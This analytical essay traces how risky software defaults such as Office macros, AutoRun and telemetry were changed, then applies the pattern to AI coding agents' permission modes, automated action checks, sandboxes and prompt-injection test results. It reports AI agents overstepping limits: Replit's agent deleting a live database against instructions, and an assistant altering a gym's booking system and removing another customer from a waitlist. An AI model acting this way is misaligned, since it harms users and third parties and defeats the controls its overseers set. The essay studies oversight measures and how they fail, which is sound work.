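In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who did not, perhaps because heavier users both hear of more incidents and see more prompts. The survey relied on self-reports and did not aim for a representative sample. If people tend to overstate their care in surveys, as Felt and colleagues suspected of Android users, the true share is higher than 61%.

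## What drove each shift

Experiments can measure how strongly people stick to a default, but the features' histories are better evidence of why a company chose that default or later changed it. The table has two columns for telemetry because Microsoft and the Go project made different choices.

| | Macros | AutoRun | JavaScript | Windows 10 telemetry | Go telemetry | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
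| Date of the main change | July 2022 | 2009 (Windows 7), 2011 (XP and Vista) | None | Spring 2018, in Europe | February 2023 | June 2024 |
| Direction | From one-click override to block, for internet files | Off for USB drives | Stayed on | From on to a forced choice | From planned opt-out to opt-in | From planned opt-out to opt-in |
| Who gained from "on" | Companies that depend on macros | Software and device makers, and their buyers | Websites and their visitors | Microsoft | The Go team | Microsoft, and people who want to search their past activity |
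| Who bore the harm | People who opened infected files, and their employers | Owners of infected computers | Visitors to malicious pages | People whose data Microsoft collected | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |
| Visible, counted abuse | Yes | Yes | Visible, partly counted | Regulators measured data, not harm | None | Demonstrations only |
| Compatibility cost of "off" | High for shared files | Moderate | Very high | None for users | None for users | None |
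| Narrower scope or replacement | Internet files only | USB drives only; AutoPlay remained | Containment | A smaller set of required data | Counts kept on the user's computer | Encryption and a sign-in check |
| Who applied pressure | Researchers for the block, customers against | Security agencies and companies for, device makers against | Some security teams | Regulators | Users and contributors | Researchers and the press |
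| Time taken | About 27 years | About 15 years | No reversal in about 30 years | Nearly 3 years | 16 days | 18 days |
| Moves the other way | Looser default in 2007; block withdrawn in July 2022 | Extended to USB drives in 2004 | Firefox hid the off switch in 2013 | A 2017 update reset Basic to Full | None | None |

The times are measured from different kinds of events. AutoRun's 15 years are counted from Windows 95, which used it only for CDs. USB drives couldn't add their own menu entries until 2004, so their risky default lasted about six and a half years. The 27 years for macros are counted from the Concept virus. But Word blocked unsigned macros by default from Word 2000 until Microsoft loosened the default in Office 2007, a change it took about 15 years to reverse. For Go and Recall, the time is counted from the announcement, when nobody was using the feature.

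### Visible abuse

AutoRun fits this explanation best. When Microsoft announced the change in April 2009, it said it was adjusting "the balance between security and usability" because of rising abuse. Device makers had concerns, so Microsoft needed good grounds to act. Shostack wrote that the proportion of infected computers with malware that used AutoRun had stood out in his analysis. He said Microsoft sent the update to a wide audience in 2011 because of what it had learned over 22 months.

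Macro abuse was just as visible. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) cites the security company Netskope, which found that malicious Office files made up 31% of the malware downloads it blocked. Another company, Expel, found that 82% of the incidents it classed as leading up to ransomware started with either macro-enabled Word documents or zipped JavaScript files, so macros alone accounted for a smaller share.

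JavaScript doesn't fit this explanation. Attackers have publicly abused it since 1996, yet browser makers have never turned it off for ordinary users. Expel's figure helps explain why. A JavaScript file unzipped and opened in Windows normally runs with the user's full permissions, while a script on a web page runs within the browser's limits. Those limits let browser makers reduce the harm without turning JavaScript off.

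Abuse also doesn't explain the timing of the shifts. Microsoft had figures on macro abuse in 2016, but it responded with an optional policy. Go and Recall changed before anyone had abused them.

### Compatibility cost

In several cases, makers left a feature on because turning it off would have broken legitimate work. Limi wanted the JavaScript checkbox gone because websites failed without scripts. This reason only partly explains why Microsoft exempted CDs from the AutoRun change. Microsoft mainly argued that worms cannot write to CD-ROMs, although it also mentioned customers' convenience. Disruption to legitimate work better explains why Microsoft withdrew the macro block in July 2022. Ducklin (2022), in *Office macro security*, wrote that more people needed internet macros, and were more inconvenienced, than one might have guessed. Many of them treated outside cloud servers as if their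 company owned them.

Those people still needed their macros when Microsoft restored the block three weeks later. The disruption had hardly changed, because Microsoft had mainly rewritten its instructions. The block was bearable because macros in most internal files kept working, and administrators could exempt locations whose internal files Windows had mistaken for internet files.

Microsoft also had reason to think that leaving macros on had become riskier. According to TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default*, Kellie Eickmeyer of Microsoft cited the growth of remote work and the move to the cloud, which gave attackers new openings. But the move to the cloud also put company spreadsheets on servers that Windows could misclassify as part of the public internet, which contributed to the complaints that led Microsoft to withdraw the block.

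Some groups' interests counted for more than others'. When Microsoft took AutoRun entries away from USB drives, Haller (2009), in *Windows 7 Autoplay*, objected on behalf of people who carry their programs on a USB drive and start them from a menu. Haller develops PortableApps.com, which supplies such a menu. He wanted Windows to keep the entries for signed files, which he argued would also make CDs safer. Microsoft still allowed the entries on discs, and large device makers could keep them by building drives that identified themselves as CDs. Haller's users had ordinary drives, so they lost the menu entry.

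### Commercial interest

Microsoft chose the default for Windows 10 telemetry, received the data, and left telemetry at Full until regulators intervened. The data had uses beyond fixing faults. The setup page had a setting called "tailored experiences", which Redmond Channel Partner said referred to how Microsoft served advertisements.

Google's Go team also stood to gain from having telemetry on by default, but it gave up that default in 16 days without any regulator's involvement. It had less to lose because the telemetry was not a source of revenue, though the change meant less accurate data and a continuing campaign to recruit volunteers. In *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry*, Cox wrote that the team would be happy if 10% of systems opted in and thrilled with 20%. He estimated that even 1% of three million installations would give fairly accurate figures if the volunteers were typical.

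Recall is also hard to explain by commercial interest, since Microsoft had made it the centrepiece of a launch. Microsoft may have turned it off by default to protect sales of the new computers, but that would be a commercial interest too. Because commercial interest can explain either default, it predicts a company's choice only if we can tell beforehand which loss the company will consider larger. For Windows telemetry that was fairly easy to guess, because few people would replace their operating system over a setting they had never seen. For Recall it was harder, because buyers could put off buying a new computer and nobody outside Microsoft knows how many would have done so.

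### Law

Privacy law explains the changes to Windows telemetry because it governs what a company does with people's data. It had little bearing on macros, AutoRun or JavaScript, where criminals caused the harm. US-CERT's criticism of AutoRun was only advisory.

Law affected one other Windows default. Microsoft planned to turn on automatic updates by default in Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. According to eWeek's *Windows XP SP2* (2004), this turned out to be illegal in some countries, so users had to choose "on" or "off" during installation. In 2018, Microsoft also made users in Europe choose their telemetry setting. The law had the same effect in both cases, although automatic updates make most people safer and full telemetry mainly helps Microsoft.

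Legal pressure also had limited results. Microsoft added new choices to Windows 10 setup and reduced the basic set of data that Windows sends, but Windows still sent that basic data when the user turned every switch off. Thurrott's *French Regulators Say Windows 10 Now Conforms to Privacy Laws* called the setup choices "privacy theater", which is too harsh given the reduction. IT Pro reported that the Dutch regulator still had concerns after Microsoft's later changes.

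### Publicity before release

Go and Recall both changed their defaults within three weeks of their announcements, after public criticism. Windows 10 also got bad press for its telemetry, enough to prompt the French investigation, but in 2017 Microsoft's setup page still had telemetry set to Full. By then hundreds of millions of people were using Windows 10. Publicity seems to work best before a feature is in use, when the maker can change the default without disrupting anyone.

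AutoRun allows a closer comparison because the company, the feature and the evidence of abuse were the same across Windows versions. Microsoft put the safer default into Windows 7 while that version was still in testing, but XP and Vista users waited 22 months longer to get it automatically. Panda Security suspected a sales motive for the delay, but people and device makers also relied on how the older versions worked, and they did not yet rely on Windows 7.

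### Conditions for a reversal

No single explanation covers every case, but together they suggest several conditions:

- Makers change a risky default quickly when criticism arrives before people rely on the feature. This is well supported, by Go, Recall and the AutoRun change in Windows 7.
- Once people rely on a feature, its maker turns it off only if it can spare most legitimate uses, either by narrowing the scope or by offering a replacement. This is also well supported. Microsoft narrowed the scope for macros and AutoRun, and browser makers dropped Flash after newer web features had replaced most of it.
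- Visible abuse comes before a change to a feature in use, but does not fix its date. Macros and AutoRun support this, and both are Microsoft's.
- If the maker can neither separate the dangerous uses nor replace the feature, it contains the feature and leaves it on. This rests on JavaScript alone, although all the major browser makers made the same choice.
- Where the maker itself benefits from a feature that people already use, it may take legal pressure to change the default. Only Windows telemetry supports this.
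- A maker may loosen a safe default that interrupts work. The evidence is Office 2007 and the withdrawal of July 2022, two decisions about the same product.

### Objections

Features whose defaults changed are easier to find than features whose defaults stayed the same, because few people write about a risky setting that a company left on without much argument. If many such settings also had visible abuse and a workable narrower scope, those conditions would be much worse at predicting a change in default than they seem.

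By 2016 Microsoft had evidence that macros were being abused, and it had a policy that could block internet macros while sparing most internal files. It still left the policy off by default for six more years. This suggests that the conditions for a reversal are a poor guide to when a maker will turn a feature off, though they may show which features it could turn off.

Microsoft made most of these decisions. It sells to organisations that keep old documents and programs for decades, so it may be unusually reluctant to make changes that stop those from working. A company whose customers replace their software every year might turn risky features off by default sooner. Mozilla and Google are the only other software makers that played much of a part in these histories, and they dealt with different kinds of feature.

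Software makers' stated reasons may not be their real ones, and sometimes they give almost none. After the macro block returned, Malwarebytes (2022) remarked that there was still "surprisingly little information" about the reasons for the changes. A company's actions can be better evidence. When US-CERT criticised the faulty off switch for AutoRun, Microsoft replied in *Comments on US-CERTs Advisory on Auto-Run* that the setting worked on computers with a particular patch. Within weeks Microsoft was sending that patch to XP users automatically, so the criticism probably had some effect, though the company may already have planned to do this.

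### The Windows XP firewall

The Windows XP firewall is a further case, outside the five histories, for testing the conditions. It discards incoming network traffic that no program on the computer requested. The firewall was off by default when XP went on sale in 2001. The risky feature in this case was the computer's openness to connections from strangers, which turning on the firewall would block.

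Few people used the firewall. According to Microsoft's *Part 2*, a technical guide to the network changes in Service Pack 2, users had to run a wizard or find the setting in a folder of network connections to turn it on, which was too difficult for many. For those who did turn it on, it blocked ordinary tasks such as sharing a printer. Seltzer (2004), in *Dont Toss That Personal Firewall*, asked why anyone would run it with those restrictions.

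In August 2003 the Blaster worm began to spread over the network through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, and computer owners did not have to open or click anything for it to reach them. Bekker (2003) reported within days, in *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm*, that Microsoft would ship new copies of XP with the firewall on. Steven Lipner, the company's director of security strategy, defended the old default as "probably the right decision when we shipped XP". An Outlook update had already raised the macro security level in Excel 2000, although Russ Cooper, who ran a security mailing list, called the firewall change the first time Microsoft had changed the defaults of an existing product.

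Microsoft made this decision before it knew the scale of the damage. It released a cleaning tool the following January. TechSpot's *Blaster worm could have infected over 8 million PCs* reports that Windows Update then found more than 16 million infected computers, and that about 8 million of them used the tool. For AutoRun, Microsoft waited for many months of figures before it automatically changed the default on XP.

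Service Pack 2 turned the firewall on for existing users in August 2004, including those who already had another company's firewall. Microsoft had spent the year reducing the compatibility cost:

- Programs that needed to accept connections could go on a list of exceptions. Windows opened the network ports they needed and closed them when the program stopped.
- By default, Windows accepted requests to share files and printers only from the local network.
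- A company could set looser rules for a laptop in the office and stricter ones for the same laptop elsewhere.
- When a program that was not on the list first tried to accept connections, Windows asked the user whether to unblock it. Only someone with administrator rights could agree.

Microsoft did not make the firewall block outgoing traffic, so a program already on the computer could still send data out. Riley, in *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2*, explained that blocking it had required dialogs that confused most people in Microsoft's tests. Seltzer gave a compatible but more commercial reason, that confused users would have called their PC maker or internet provider for help.

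Many programs still "broke" in the weeks and months after the release because of the tighter security, according to SC Media, but Microsoft kept the firewall on. In 2022, it withdrew the macro block within weeks of the block reaching the main release channel. The firewall's exceptions list may partly explain the difference, because Windows offered to unblock a program when it failed, while Office users who ran into the macro block got a button that led to an article.

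The firewall therefore supports the conditions about visible abuse and narrower scope, though it is a limited test because it is another Microsoft product whose default changed. Microsoft turned the firewall on by default a year after Blaster, but blocked internet macros 23 years after Melissa. It probably acted faster on the firewall because Blaster needed no help from the victim. Macros usually needed a click, so Microsoft could keep hoping, as it did with the 2007 redesign, that a better warning would solve the problem. JavaScript can also do harm without a click, but browser makers could contain it.

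Microsoft blocked the route the Blaster worm had used, but in the same release it let USB drives add entries to the AutoPlay menu, which gave worms a new way to spread.

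## How the permission defaults of AI agents have moved

Claude Code's permission defaults have changed several times since Anthropic released the agent in early 2025. At first, the agent asked the user before editing a file or running a command. Since August 2026, new sessions on individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions and the user sees few prompts.

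### The original prompts

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to change them, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, calls this the simplest defence available. Anthropic thought it could work because the users were developers, who could read a command and judge what it would do. By October 2025, a few harmless commands were exempt, such as one that prints a line of text.

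Approval fatigue set in within weeks. According to Anthropic's usage data, people approved about 93% of permission prompts. Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for signs that the agent had gone wrong. Anthropic doubts that this will keep working, because agents now write more complicated commands and people increasingly run several agents at once.

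People who were tired of permission prompts could start Claude Code in bypass mode with the option "--dangerously-skip-permissions". In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox, described in *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025). In the sandbox, the agent could change files only in the project's folder and needed the user's approval to reach a new internet address. Otherwise it ran mostly without asking, and Anthropic reported that permission prompts fell by 84%. But the sandbox was off by default, so anyone who kept the default still saw all the prompts.

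### From opt-in to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview that users had to switch on. *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the existing defaults "purposefully conservative" and said they kept users from starting a large task and walking away. At that stage Anthropic presented auto mode as safer than bypass mode but still advised people to use it in an isolated environment, and warned that auto mode's check could allow some risky actions and block some harmless ones.

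Less than five months later, auto mode was the default:

| Date | Change in Claude Code | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Asks before edits, commands and network use | All |
| October 2025 | Sandbox available | Those whose users turn it on |
| 24 March 2026 | Auto mode available | Team plan, with Enterprise and programming-interface customers to follow |
| May 2026 | Auto mode available | Pro plan |
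| Early June 2026 | Auto mode available | Customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud |
| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode by default | New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25 and 28 September 2026 | Auto mode by default | New sessions in a terminal or in VS Code, on every plan and provider |
| 29 September 2026 | Auto mode by default | Some unattended runs |
| 16 October 2026 | Back to asking by default | The same unattended runs |

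Until July 2026, the mode that asked about everything was called "default". Anthropic renamed it "Manual" that month, according to *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, and about six weeks later it stopped being the default. The old name still works in settings files, so writing "default" there now selects Manual rather than the current default mode.

Anthropic announced the August change a week in advance, and Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed on the day that it had taken effect. Customers had been paying for the computing time the check uses. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its individual and team plans for that time, so they would not pay extra for a default they had not chosen.

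Auto mode stayed opt-in at first for enterprise customers and for those who reach Claude through the programming interface or another company's cloud, so that their administrators could review the change. Anthropic said it planned to make auto mode their default within about a month, but the switch took about six weeks from the August change and was complete by the end of September. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in Manual, as do sessions with older models that auto mode does not support.

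People who had turned off Claude Code's telemetry also kept the old permission default until 25 September. Anthropic releases many changes in stages through settings that the program downloads, and installations with telemetry turned off did not download them. Few users would have expected turning off telemetry to have this effect.

Anthropic reversed itself once. According to its release notes, it made auto mode the default on 29 September for unattended runs that went through other companies' clouds or had telemetry off. Seventeen days later it returned these runs to Manual, without giving a reason. Manual refuses any action that nobody has approved in advance, so scripts that had worked for two weeks may have started to fail. Microsoft's reversal in July 2022 went the other way, restoring a looser default by withdrawing its macro block.

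The change has also spread beyond programming. On 21 October Anthropic turned auto mode on by default in Claude Science, another of its apps that runs code. The next day it announced that most Claude apps would follow within a week on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* explains that the company's browser agent still asks before making a purchase or sharing personal data. The agent is off by default on Enterprise plans.

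### Smaller changes in both directions

Between the big changes, Anthropic adjusted the permissions for many individual actions, tightening some and loosening others. In June 2026 it made Claude Code ask before writing to files that can run code, such as the scripts a terminal loads when it starts. Claude Code asks even in a mode that otherwise accepts every edit to a project.

In September the company changed what happens by default when the agent tries to delete something critical, such as the whole home directory, and nobody answers the prompt. Until then the agent waited for an answer. Now Claude Code refuses the command after two minutes, and the agent looks for another way. Refusing protects the files and lets an overnight job continue.

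On 9 November, by contrast, Anthropic loosened the rules for "mods", extensions that change how Claude Code behaves. Claude can write mods, and in auto mode and bypass mode, Claude Code now turns on the ones Claude writes without asking the user.

### Whom the new default reaches

By the summer of 2026, many users had already moved away from the old default. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (one typed into the terminal). In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

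Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do whatever a shell command can. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written rules. If they are percentages of all active users, almost everyone with a rule had let the agent run nearly anything. If they cover only users with rules, about half of those users had, or roughly a quarter of all active users.

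For people whose rules let commands run without review, auto mode is stricter than the mode they had been using. Claude Code ignores the broadest of those rules while auto mode is on, so auto mode's check reviews commands that used to run unseen. Auto mode is looser for people who read every prompt. Similarly, Office 2007's new default was safer for people who had lowered their macro security and less safe for people who had left it alone.

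The new default does not change sessions in bypass mode, which had the least protection. Users still get bypass mode if they start Claude Code with the bypass option or have saved it as a preference. Anthropic can only ask them to switch, and it does so once.

Claude Code now more often encourages people in Manual mode to switch to auto mode. Newer versions can add "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to the prompt for a shell command, and when the agent presents a plan, the first menu option is to approve it and use auto mode. Willis argued that firms work to keep customers in defaults the firms favour and to get them out of defaults they don't. Manual mode is easy to reach, one keystroke from auto mode in the terminal, but people who chose it for safety will repeatedly see the invitation to leave it.

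Anthropic's case that people no longer read permission prompts also relies on a comparison with plans, which Claude Code can write before a large task and submit for approval. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they review plans more carefully.

Users probably do review plans more carefully than commands, but comparing how often they reject each exaggerates the difference. Many users presumably reject a plan because they want the work done another way, and the menu option for this, "No, keep planning", makes rejection an ordinary step in the conversation. A request to run a project's tests gives them little to disagree with. A careful user could therefore reject four plans in ten and almost no commands. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention because the right answer was known.

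### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 for how much harm the agent had done, and again for how clearly the user had asked for it. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for harm, deleting rows from a live company database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

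Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for. Anthropic found a lower rate in auto mode at every level of severity.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions. Most sessions are presumably uneventful, so the rate of serious harm across all sessions should be far lower than 6.3% or 2.4%. The percentages also don't show which mode is safer per session, because that also depends on how often the safety systems flagged sessions in each mode, which Anthropic did not publish.

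Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones. At 6.3%, 63 of those contained serious harm. If the systems also flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions, 24 of those contained serious harm, and auto mode was much safer. If they flagged 3,000, the number was 72, and auto mode was slightly worse. The two modes would be equal if the systems flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. This is possible because auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives the systems more to flag. But longer sessions also give the agent more chances to do harm, so comparing harm per session puts auto mode at a disadvantage.

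The people using each mode also differed. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so its users had all chosen it, and it did not work with older models. Some manual sessions may have had more accidents because they ran on a weaker model. Since so many users had broad rules, a person did not necessarily approve each command in a Manual mode session.

Even so, the people in this data were working on their own projects and had something to lose, unlike those in the experiment. The difference was in the same direction as in the experiment, and the sessions with prompts clearly had serious accidents. The data isn't enough to determine how much of the difference was due to the check.

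### Productivity and human review

The new default is also commercially attractive. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes proposed for a shared project) than people who didn't use it. But those users chose auto mode and may have relied on agents more heavily anyway, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure the quality of the code. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) gives another company figure, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

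Vorwerck, who works at Anthropic, interviewed engineers at three customers. All were satisfied, but the limits they set on auto mode are more informative than their praise. Kai Zhou of Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all the code he writes but approves each step himself when Claude reviews a colleague's work on his behalf. Chad Kunsman of Gusto, a software company, leaves auto mode when he works on live systems and checks those actions by hand. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health set the check not to approve messages to other people.

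Anthropic still gives similar advice for high-stakes changes to live systems, and its documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". To follow this advice, users have to recognize a high-stakes change and switch modes before the agent acts. An experienced engineer will probably do that. The default matters most for people who have never opened the settings, and they may not know that another mode exists. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep going instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, so they have fewer chances to notice that a change is high-stakes.

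### An automated check or a sandbox

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. A sandbox applies the same rules every time, whereas an AI model's judgement may vary. He particularly doubted that a model could reliably protect against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads.

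Others welcomed auto mode. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Code, Cowork and Codex #6*, called it "very obviously The Way, if done properly". Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said almost everyone at Anthropic used it.

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, Willison agreed that it was better than asking people to approve actions every few steps. He noted that the check had let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, but prompt injection worried him more. He wanted more independent confirmation that Anthropic had dealt with it, and said he would put more effort into running agents where they could not reach anything worth stealing or breaking.

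Anthropic partly agrees. Its engineers wrote in May that protection by a model "will never be 100% effective" and cannot be the only safeguard. At that time the check caught about 83% of the actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organisation, later helped Anthropic improve the check, and the share of Apollo's simulated attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were much more malicious than Claude's ordinary mistakes, so neither rate can be used to predict how often the check fails in normal use.

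Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection separately. None of the lab's 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. In bypass mode, which has no check, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The models resisted nearly all the attacks without the check, so the test shows little about how much auto mode's check adds.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new thing the agent needs. A developer's agent may need to download a software package, push code to a server or query a database, and a sandbox that blocks network access stops all of these. If the sandbox asks the user to approve each exception, the user has to answer permission prompts again.

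The key question is how often that happens. The October 2025 sandbox removed 84% of prompts, so a session that would have had 100 still had 16. That may be few enough for people to read, especially as each one concerns something unusual. But the figure covers people who chose the sandbox, probably because it suited their work. People whose agents constantly need the network would see more prompts and be more likely to turn the sandbox off.

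The two methods also prevent different accidents. A sandbox protects everything outside it whatever the agent does, but the agent can still ruin the project it is working on inside it. An automated check can detect a deletion unrelated to the user's request, but it will sometimes be wrong. Claude Code users can have both at once, and in September Anthropic extended its check to commands inside the sandbox when the check runs on the company's servers. The disagreement is about which protection people should get by default. Claude Code turns on the check and leaves the sandbox optional.

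Anthropic chose differently for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. It reasoned that people who are not programmers can't be expected to judge a shell command, so it runs Cowork's commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine can access only the folder the user has selected and Claude's own settings folder. An outside report showed that data could still leave through an internet address that Anthropic had approved, and the company had to restrict what the agent could do there.

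### Codex and other agents

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has no network access by default, according to OpenAI's documentation from mid-2026. The operating system also enforces a sandbox that usually confines Codex to the current project. Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to go beyond it. The user answers these requests by default, but a setting called "approvals_reviewer" can send them to a second AI agent instead.

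That second agent reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the limits on files and network stay the same regardless of who reviews the requests. So a user who turns on automated review in Codex still has the sandbox, whereas the default in Claude Code is automated review without a sandbox.

Anthropic published results from the Trajectory Labs test, which it paid for. In the test, 5.83% of the prompt injections succeeded against Codex with automated review, and none succeeded against Claude Code. The test left out the safeguards that both companies build into their browser extensions, and Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since updated the review agent. Because the agents had a browser, the test measured how well each product handled hostile web pages, not how well a sandbox without network access would have protected a developer.

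Both companies also offer a mode without these protections. In Codex it is called full access, which OpenAI defines as no sandbox and no approval prompts. The company's internal rules for Codex are partly stricter and partly looser than the public default. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a sandbox that employees cannot turn off, a list of permitted network destinations, and automated review instead of review by the user.

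Defaults varied widely across four other products at the end of 2025. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had begun running the agent's commands on Macs in a sandbox without internet access. GitHub's Copilot agent in VS Code asked the user before running terminal commands. Google's Gemini CLI asked before changing files or running commands, and had an option called "YOLO" that approved everything. In test versions of Windows 11, Microsoft kept its experimental agent features off by default, and only an administrator could turn them on. These companies update their products often, so any of these defaults may have changed in 2026.

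### Incidents that changed a default

Anthropic made most of its changes in response to complaints about too many prompts, but some followed security reports. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported several flaws in Claude Code to the company, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. When a user opens a new project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. It used to read the project's settings, which could start programs, before asking. Anthropic changed the order, so Claude Code now waits for the user's answer first.

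AutoRun had the same weakness, since a person who opened something prepared by a stranger could run the stranger's program without meaning to. Anthropic's problem was easier to fix, though, because few projects depended on having their settings read a moment earlier, while device makers had built products around AutoRun. Users still have to judge whether to trust a folder, and since they opened it to work on it, most will probably say yes.

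Anthropic has also limited what a project's settings can do after the user has accepted the project. They cannot start a session in auto or bypass mode. In autumn 2026 Anthropic stopped them from connecting Claude to the Chrome browser or loosening a sandbox that an administrator requires. Project settings can still tighten the agent's permissions.

Replit, whose agent builds and runs software online, made a different kind of change after an accident in July 2025. The agent deleted the live database of the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to make any changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was beginning to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Unlike Lemkin's instruction, the separation works even if the agent disobeys.

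## What the pattern forecasts for AI agents

The earlier features suggest three possible outcomes for agents' default settings by the end of 2028. Agents may keep their broad abilities but work inside tighter limits, as JavaScript does. Makers may leave agents on but block a few kinds of action, such as deleting files, making payments or sending data out, as Microsoft did with internet macros and AutoRun on USB drives. Publicity or law may force makers to get the user's consent before turning on features that record or share personal data, as happened with Recall and, in Europe, with Windows telemetry. All three could happen, because they concern different parts of an agent.

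Makers are unlikely to turn off agents' ability to act. Go and Recall changed their defaults within weeks because nobody relied on them yet, whereas many developers now use agents every day. The latest big change also gave agents more freedom, when Claude Code stopped asking for permission before most actions.

### How agents differ from the earlier features

Word still works as a word processor without macros, but an agent that can't act is only a chatbot. Turning off actions by default would remove what customers pay for. This makes an "off" default much less likely, and makes containment and narrow blocks more likely, because they leave most of the product working.

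Agents can also do harm without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, described an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage by agents with no attacker involved, though Cyera sells AI security products. Such accidents push makers towards narrow blocks, probably sooner than with macros, because the victim is often the maker's own customer and there is no criminal to blame. They also strengthen the case for legal rules, since the person removed from the waiting list had no say in how someone else set up an agent.

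Unlike a macro, which does the same thing until somebody rewrites it, an agent can behave differently after its maker replaces the model, even if every setting stays the same. Makers can therefore reduce accidents by improving the model instead of blocking actions, which favours looser defaults over time. However, a more capable model may also find risky shortcuts that the old one missed, so a setting that was safe with one model may not be safe with the next. Defaults for agents will probably change more often than those of the earlier features, sometimes becoming looser and sometimes stricter.

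One approval can also cover many steps. In Claude Code, a user who approves a plan can switch the whole session to auto mode with the same keystroke. When Claude first tries to read a file outside the project, the user can give one answer for all later reads (Anthropic). Office's trusted documents had a similar weakness, but a trusted macro kept doing what it had done before. With an agent, the user approves actions that the agent has not yet chosen. This favors containment over permission prompts, because a limit on what the agent can reach still applies at every later step.

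### How extra actions can cancel a better check

A safer default can lead to more harm in total if people let agents do more once the prompts stop. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode's check let through 11%. The expected harm is

number of actions × share that are dangerous × share of those missed × average severity.

If only the share missed changes, harm per action falls by a factor of 86.4 ÷ 11, or about 7.8. An agent that takes about eight times as many actions would therefore do as much harm as before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous:

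| | People approve each action | Automated check, same amount of work | Automated check, 7.8 times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 78,000 |
| Dangerous actions | 10 | 10 | 78 |
| Dangerous actions that go ahead | 8.6 | 1.1 | 8.6 |

The figure of one in 1,000 doesn't affect the break-even point, but the calculation assumes that dangerous actions are equally common and equally severe in both cases. That may be wrong. An agent working alone for hours can build on its own mistake before anyone notices. If this doubled the average severity, about four times as many actions would cancel the gain. If instead a better model made dangerous actions half as common, it would take nearly sixteen times as many to cancel it.

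The share of dangerous actions missed is also uncertain. In Yan's experiment, people missed about 40% of the excessive actions and the model missed about 46%, so using the model brought no gain that could be cancelled. Among real Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious harm was 2.6 times as common with manual approval as in auto mode. That gap is much smaller than eightfold, although it compares flagged sessions, not individual actions.

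Anthropic has not published how many more actions agents take in auto mode. Its customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. If their agents also took 25% more actions, harm would still fall by 84%. Anthropic also says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. If that meant nine times as many actions, harm would rise by about 15%. The true increase in actions is probably between these two figures, since part of the longer stretch only replaces time the agent used to spend waiting for an answer.

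This calculation covers one user, but the number of agent users is growing too, so accidents could become more common in the news even as each action becomes safer. That matters for the forecast because makers and regulators respond to accidents they can see.

### Tighter containment, as with JavaScript

Browser makers left JavaScript on because nothing could replace it and they could not separate harmful scripts from useful ones in advance. Agents' commands are hard to separate for the same reason, since the same command to delete a folder may clear out temporary files or destroy a week's work. If agent makers follow this precedent, they will let agents run and restrict what the agents can reach.

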